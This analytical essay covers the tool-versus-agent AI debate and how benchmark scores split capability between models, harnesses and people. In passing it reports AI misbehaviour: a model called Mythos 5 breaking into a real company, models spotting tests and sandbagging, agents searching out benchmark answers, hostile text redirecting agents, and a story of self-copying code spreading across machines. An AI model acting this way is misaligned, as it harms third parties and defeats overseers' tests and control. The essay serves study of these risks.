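The best-known defence of AI as a tool, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), uses Google Maps as its example, so it doesn't rely on the absence of search. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was reviewing the organization that later became MIRI. He complained that it simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

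Karnofsky describes both tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays the answer in a form people can understand, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that scores many routes by distance and traffic and displays the best. A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, so they could build a very intelligent system without the instruction to act. He thought such a system might misunderstand a question but would have no reason to deceive anyone.

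Google Maps looks like an optimizer under the inner-search definition, because it searches through routes for one with a high score. Karnofsky's argument depends instead on what happens to the result and what the score measures. A misleading display can't improve a score that measures only how long a route would take. But if the score measures how long the driver's journey will take after she sees the screen, the program could do better by showing a fake traffic jam on the scenic road she prefers.

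Karnofsky anticipated several objections. One was that a tool might do something dangerous to collect more data. He answered that the tool should treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, display a recommendation to collect it. Another was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over others. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories about how to make agents safe, so stopping them would require security measures.

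The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents even if nobody was especially reckless. He points out that people would rather be driven somewhere than given directions. As the AI improves, the human also accounts for a larger share of the delay. If a program takes ten seconds to find a trade and a person takes ten seconds to approve it, removing the person doubles the speed. Once the program needs only one second, removing the person makes the process eleven times as fast.

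The same happened in chess games where people could use computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that the machine suggested. From about 2007, by Branwen's account, players increasingly lost through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The experiments on human-AI teams had a similar result, since the teams on average did worse than the better partner alone.

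Branwen also doubts that human approval makes a tool safe. The person checking an answer may miss that it is dangerous, especially once she trusts the system, and a summary may leave out the most important drawback. He again uses map software as an example. The many drivers who follow its advice, whom he calls "appendages" of the tool, can together make traffic worse, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

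In a textbook version, 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning by one of two routes. One is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the other is a wide road followed by a narrow one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, while a narrow road takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the map software adds a short cut, taking almost no time, that joins the two narrow roads. The first driver to use it needs only 40 minutes, so the software recommends it to everybody. With all 4,000 cars using both narrow roads, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to a wide road, because that journey would take 85 minutes.

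The software has only displayed routes, each driver has approved hers, and each route is the fastest available. Karnofsky's safeguard works on one route at a time, so it can't catch harm from thousands of people following good advice at once.

Branwen's other main argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless. It can do better when it benefits from choosing which data to learn from, how long to calculate or which part of the input to examine. This is a persuasive case for the value of making choices, but many of these choices happen inside the program. A system that decides which corner of a photograph to examine could still leave every action in the world to its user, so Karnofsky could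 accept it as a tool. Running new experiments, however, usually means doing something outside the computer.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, agreed that AI would come to do nearly everything but denied that this requires a general-purpose agent. He expected a growing collection of services, each performing some range of tasks, such as translating a document. Agents would be one type of product among many. One of the services would be developing new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself.

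The account relies on separating learning from use. Drexler's later essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing* observes that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. An adult with a certain kind of amnesia may be an expert yet learn nothing new. Humans normally learn and act at the same time, but AI developers can train a system, test it and then put a fixed version to work. Drexler concludes that intelligence is a resource people can direct, and that treating it as a being is a mistake carried over from thinking about humans.

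The separation gives developers a chance to find out what a system does before anyone depends on it, which they could not do if the system rewrote itself every night. But the separation is incomplete, because a language model with frozen weights can still adapt to its prompt, and an assistant with a memory carries information from one day to the next. A test of the fixed version may therefore not cover what the system does after a month of use.

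Drexler lists ways in which AI services could help malicious people or make dangerous agents easier to build, and says more study is needed on how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging. His prediction that agents would add little value has held up less well so far, since developers have put a lot of effort into turning language models into agents.

### A text predictor in a loop

A calculator is a tool if we consider it on its own. Suppose a programmer puts it inside software that reads share prices, uses the calculator to find the most profitable trade and places the order. If we consider the whole system, it is an agent in Karnofsky's sense. The calculator works as it did before, so inspecting it would not reveal that it is now part of an agent.

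Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, tells a story about a language model that predicts text very well but, like a calculator, has no wants and no memory from one answer to the next. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two websites. He asks for a better way, and it replies with a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

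The model produced this answer, like the first, because it is a plausible reply from a helpful and intelligent assistant. But a computer running the program would be pursuing paperclips. The aim is in a line of text at the top of the program, the ideas and the code come from the model, and the power to act comes from the computer. Without the instruction to run the code, only a list of suggestions would be left. With a much worse model in the same loop, the code would probably crash.

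In the story, the owner reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the owner had run it. The program might have failed or placed many orders. It might also have led to copies that noticed how badly they were coordinating, wrote better versions of themselves and spread to every machine within reach. This last outcome is speculation and requires a very capable model, while the earlier ones only require somebody to run the code.

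Veedrac concludes that the danger lies in strong optimization, and that agents are just an effective means that a strong optimizer will find. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objects that it is "clearly false" to treat agency as independent of optimization power, on any reasonable definitions of the two. The objection has some force, because a system that steers the world strongly towards a result is close to being an agent. But the objection applies to whole systems, and the story still shows that a model can lack a goal while the program that calls it has one.

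In 2022 the owner had to copy the program and run it himself. Developers now build the loop into the product. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the change similarly. A language model by itself turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing, while an agent runs the model in a loop that observes, reasons, acts and builds up a memory. He writes that a growing number of the AI systems now in use are agents, enough for certain failures to recur: they use far more resources than anyone intended, or hostile text that they read redirects them.

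Foster also explains why the loop brings back the danger that a lookup table avoids. Older automated trading systems carry out strategies that analysts wrote beforehand. A language-model agent receives a goal in ordinary English and works out its own course of action, using tools whose effects nobody has fully described to it. Its developers can't read its plans in advance, because it makes them while running.

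### What would make each inference hold

The argument that an AI is safe because it does no search and has no goal can be sound if it applies to the whole system for as long as people use it. This requires that nothing around the AI component supplies a goal, calls the component repeatedly and carries out its answers. A translation model meets this condition when its output goes to a reader, but not when it goes to software that answers emails and makes payments. A developer who gives the model to others can vouch only for the first of these uses.

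People must also be able to judge the output before they act on it. A driver can check a route against her knowledge of the town, but few chemists could spot the one dangerous step in a long synthesis an AI designed. If thousands of people take the advice, someone also has to look at the combined effect, since no single user will see it.

Inferring goals from skill requires evidence that a system chooses actions for their results, and that it does so outside the task it is skilled at. The fact that a chess network protects its king is no reason to expect it to protect itself from being switched off, because being switched off isn't part of the game. The causal test would give better evidence if it were applied in a setting where the suspected goal would affect what the system does.

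For agents built on language models, whether the goals are the agent's own matters less than either argument assumes. If an agent plans well enough to see that being switched off would stop it from finishing, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether its goal came from training or from a user's prompt. Mythos 5's goal came from a test, but it still broke into a real company.

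## Attributing capability when AI systems are evaluated

Nobody can test a model's weights in isolation. Software called a harness has to turn each question into input, control how much of the earlier work the model sees, carry out the model's actions and stop it when the budget runs out. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its harness, budget and test environment, and sometimes a person.

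The number of attempts allowed can by itself change a score a great deal. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. If the harness allows 20 independent attempts and can identify a successful one, the same model succeeds about 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A test can also be stricter and count a question only if the model answers it correctly on every attempt. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet-analysis test correctly in all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, the model would get about 91% right on a single attempt and almost 100% right at least once in five. Which of these figures matters depends on the use, since an accountant needs the right answer every time but a burglar trying a lock needs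 to succeed only once.

It can be unclear which model a score measures. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Excluding them makes sense for measuring Fable, but a customer deciding what to buy might want to count them, because the fallback model would do part of the customer's work too.

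### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with humans, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the player finished 60% of the games. Humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates the average human tester would score only 48%.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The costs are for a whole run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

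| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

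The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary (compaction). Barack and Jaegle would say the two columns describe different agents-in-context.

The 62.7% score is suitable for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all get the same minimal interface. It doesn't show that Astra is incapable of scoring the remaining 37%, since the same model gets nearly all of it with a better memory. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what a customer can get from Astra through OpenAI's own interface, at least on games like these. But we can't compare it with another model's score in the Standard harness. We also can't learn much from it about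 which effort setting is best, because every setting in that column scores close to the maximum.

ARC Prize still thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the model must decide what to keep. That is reasonable to test, since choosing what to remember is part of learning a game. But human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves, so the adapter is in one respect closer to the conditions in which people played. ARC Prize doesn't claim that either score shows Astra is an AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world.

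OpenAI had raised the memory problem in July, before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It had tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

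OpenAI gains from higher scores. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found the same kind of improvement, which makes OpenAI's explanation more convincing. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them.

Reports of a score sometimes omit the harness used to obtain it. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without mentioning the harness in that sentence. News reports then compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage had done this. Astra leads Sol by 92 points in the mixed comparison, but by 55 when both use the Standard harness.

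TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's July test, but it scored 38.3%, compared with Astra's 99.9%. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games, but the gap is hard to explain unless Astra itself is much better at such games.

There is also no single figure for the harness's contribution, because it depends on the effort level. Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter adds 81 points at low effort and 36 at maximum effort. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one in the adapter. The best combination in those two rows scores 81 points more than the worst, and whichever change is made first gets most of the credit for that rise. A Shapley value, which averages over the two possible orders, would assign 58 points to the harness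 and 23 to effort. Part of this pattern arises because scores cannot exceed 100%, so more effort might still help in the adapter on a harder test.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict where patrols would go. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such tools. The harness provided a place to run the code, but Astra wrote the solvers itself, just as Mythos 5 made the malicious package itself. If the harness had come with a maze solver, the same score would have been much weaker evidence of Astra's ability.

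The gap between harnesses has persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The two models were 2.5 points apart with adapters and 20.5 points apart without them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the Standard harness, 81.2%, so the question "which model is best at ARC-AGI-3?" is incomplete unless it names the harness.

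### Separating the model from the harness

Measuring how much a model and a harness each contribute requires running the same model in several harnesses and several models in the same harness. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) present a shared system for doing this. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total.

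Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons. Similarly, Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model performs best at its highest effort setting.

Kapoor and Stroebl also published the complete logs, which are valuable because a score doesn't show how an agent got its answers. In some runs, agents searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. If an agent finds the answer that way, its score depends on what was on the internet as well as on the agent's skill.

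The leaderboard has since grown. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 runs from it, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds (another word for harnesses). Because these tests are expensive, many combinations are missing, and only nine models appear on every benchmark. One scaffold is used on eight of the nine benchmarks, and a different shared scaffold links the ninth to the rest.

These overlaps let us estimate some results that nobody has measured. Suppose model A scores 60% in harness X and 50% in harness Y, and model B scores 40% in Y but has never run in X. If every model scores 10 points higher in X than in Y, B should score 50% in X. But Astra's results show that a harness's effect on scores can vary greatly even between settings of one model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* therefore claims only to partly separate the effects of model, benchmark and scaffold.

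Its subtitle is *More Tasks Won't (Always) Fix An Agent Leaderboard*. For example, running model B on a thousand more tasks in harness Y would give a very precise score for B in Y, but the estimate for B in harness X would remain almost as uncertain as before, because most of that uncertainty comes from not having run B in X.

### A novice with a language model

In some tests the surroundings include a person. In an uplift trial, researchers give some people a tool, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do. The result also depends on the people, so it can differ greatly from the tool's score on a benchmark.

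In biology, for example, leading language models do better than experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) points out that such tests don't involve manual skill. They also don't show whether a beginner would know what to ask, or could use the answer in the middle of a long and complicated job.

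Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. In the group with language models, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

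Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the first group would have made the groups almost equal. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from these numbers puts the effect of language models between about 9 percentage points worse and 6 points better. By a standard formula, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if language models raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The trial is decent evidence against an enormous benefit, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

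The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, which suggests such a benefit, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't measure how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help a novice. Better models might help a lot if the hard part is diagnosing what went wrong, but only a little if it is keeping a steady hand.

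In a trial like this, the novice does some of the work that a harness does in a benchmark, such as deciding what to ask, what to keep and when to try again. If novices ask poor questions, the results won't reflect the model's knowledge. That is appropriate if the worry is about novices. A trained biologist and the same model would form a different system, which would need its own trial.

### What companies and lawmakers choose to test

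AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and apply them to models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes and comments on OpenAI's account of its latest tests. That account places both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but only Astra at the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

The tests behind such labels include much more than the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls for tests that approximate what an adversary could get out of a model, using the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. The framework treats the result as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. It also covers agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier and major changes to how OpenAI offers an existing model.

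The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, took a similar approach. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or bypass the safeguards, and to consider what attackers could gain from scaffolding, further training and expert prompting. Anthropic also committed to reassessing a model after six months' worth of improvements in such methods. Under this policy, a model's capability could therefore rise while its weights stayed the same.

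In both documents, "this model has a dangerous capability" is shorthand for "someone could do this with the model and good surroundings". That is sensible for a company that can control its model but not everything people connect to it. But the shorthand leaves out how much that person can spend. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost per task. On work of that kind, someone with a fixed budget could make about five attempts with Sol for each attempt with Astra, so Sol could be more useful even though it scores lower on a single attempt.

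The test is also part of the surroundings. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested may have a capability that the test doesn't reveal. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section on this problem and on deliberate underperformance. Mythos 5's break-ins, by contrast, happened because it mistook a real setting for a simulation.

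Under the EU AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act has different rules for models and systems. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its purpose, so software that screens job applicants is high-risk, while a spam filter built on the same model generally isn't.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models depend on what a model can do, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is a fact about how the model was made. Regulators can also consider test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Providers of the most capable models have to test them and reduce the risks they pose to society at large.

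This division works when the danger clearly comes from the model or from a particular use. It works less well when a company builds an unusually capable agent around an ordinary model for a purpose that isn't on the high-risk list. The model's provider may never have tested that combination, and the company that built the agent may have few duties under the Act.

### Capability that appears only in groups

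AI systems can also be part of one another's surroundings. Suppose a job has three steps and three agents are each good at a different one, with a 90% chance of doing that step correctly and a 10% chance on each of the others. An agent working alone finishes the job about 1% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each agent takes the step it is good at, they finish the job together 73% of the time. An evaluator who tested each agent alone on the whole job would conclude that none of them could do it.

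*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence. It argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents with complementary skills and ways of acting, none of which is generally intelligent. The paper compares them to people in firms and markets. Traders who see only that the price of copper has risen will use less of it, so the market adjusts to a mine closure even though most of them never hear about it. The paper proposes monitoring and regulating the transactions between agents as well as testing each agent.

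*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* similarly argues that developers underestimate the capabilities and risks of AI agents because they focus on individual models. It adapts the causal definition of agency into three conditions. A system must produce actions towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A group of agents might meet these conditions better than its members do. The objective can come from a person, because the definition only requires the system to choose how to pursue it.

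Both papers draw mostly on other fields, so they show that such groups are possible but not how soon they will be common. Groups also face problems that the three-step example leaves out, since agents can misunderstand one another and a hundred copies of one model may all make the same mistake. But the possibility is no longer only theoretical. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had acted together in a security incident.

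Evaluating a group also requires deciding which agents belong to it. In a firm, the members and their tasks are fairly clear, but in a market agents come and go. An evaluator can test a particular team on a particular job, but there is no obvious point at which to stop testing what these agents could do with any others they might meet.

### The cost of misplaced credit

Crediting a model with its harness's work mostly costs people money and leads to bad choices. A company that buys access to GPT-6 Astra because of its 99.9% score, then runs it in software that discards its reasoning, may get a score closer to 62.7%. It may also pay more, since the adapter was cheaper at every effort setting in ARC Prize's tests. A government could make the same mistake by concluding from the higher score that the model is equally dangerous wherever it runs.

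If people credit the harness with the model's work, they may restrict the wrong thing. Someone who believed that Astra's score "came from a harness" might keep the harness secret and hand out the model. But very few people can build another Astra, while retained reasoning and compaction aren't hard to imitate, and a competent programmer can supply memory in many other ways. According to Faisal, the research paper that won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 contest gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history with code.

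Judging a component safe because it is weak alone is probably the most dangerous mistake. Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, reports that the small model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3's public games by itself and 96.42 with notes written by the stronger GPT-5.6. With the notes, it also needed only a third as much output per game. Agno is advertising its own product, and notes on games the stronger model has already played may work like Notto's notebook, supplying answers somebody else found. But an evaluator who had tested only the small model would have badly underestimated what it could do with a few pages of text.

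A strong helper isn't always necessary. ARC Prize gave its first 2026 milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to the research group Tufa Labs, whose entry was a small open-source model that plays by writing and running code. Tufa Labs went on to win that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the Standard harness. The conditions differed, though, and entrants could design their own harnesses.

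A customer who buys the wrong model because of a mistake of this kind can switch to another the next month, but a developer that publishes a model's weights because of one can't take them back.

### A procedure for attribution

An evaluator can avoid the worst of these mistakes by stating the system's boundary before testing. Suppose a developer is thinking of publishing a small model's weights and worries that the model could help people break into computers. The evaluator could ask whether a skilled programmer with the weights, a month and £10,000 of computing could use the model to break into a typical company. This is more precise than asking whether the model is dangerous, because it specifies what is inside the system. The developer's own filters are outside it, since anyone with the weights can run the model without them.

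The evaluator can then change one part at a time. The model might succeed at 4% of the test break-ins by itself, 15% with a memory and 10% with somewhere to run code. Adding the two gains predicts 21% with both, but the model might actually succeed at 40%. To catch this, the evaluator should also start from the complete system and take parts away, as with the website-repair system. Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed is equally important, because it shows whether an older, already public model would do just as well.

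An evaluation should give the AI system the best surroundings that the users being considered could plausibly supply. For a criminal gang, these might include a good harness, many attempts and notes from a stronger model, but they wouldn't include the developer's staff. A product that thousands of novices will use should be tested with novices, as in Hong and colleagues' trial. A test with weak surroundings can show that a capability exists, but failing such a test is poor evidence that it doesn't.

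Attributing capability to one part of an AI system also requires knowing what is kept when someone copies that part. Copying a model's weights also copies the skill it gained in training, and its notes can be moved to another model as plain text. A harness can be copied if its code is public, and otherwise someone can often rewrite it. The developer's monitoring and its power to close an account are not copied. A novice who loses access to a language model keeps whatever she has learned from it, which an uplift trial could measure by having her repeat the task without the model.

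The obvious objection is that nobody can test every combination of model and scaffold. Pairing just the 54 models and 13 scaffolds in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* on all nine benchmarks would give 6,318 combinations. With 50 tasks each, at the average cost of Kapoor and Stroebl's runs, testing them would cost about $580,000. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost nearly $360,000 for one model on one benchmark. However much an evaluator spends, somebody may publish a better harness soon afterwards.

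Most decisions don't require testing every combination of parts. An attacker can drop any part that doesn't help, so the evaluator should look for strong combinations and can ignore most weak ones. Cheap tests on a few tasks can show which parts make a large difference, and the evaluator can then focus the expensive tests on those. The strongest combination found shows the minimum that a determined user could achieve. Such a user might do better, so a developer needs a safety margin below the threshold that worries it.

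The size of the margin should depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can test it again when a better harness appears, and withdraw it if the result is alarming. After publishing the weights, the company can still run the test, but people with copies can keep using them whatever the result.
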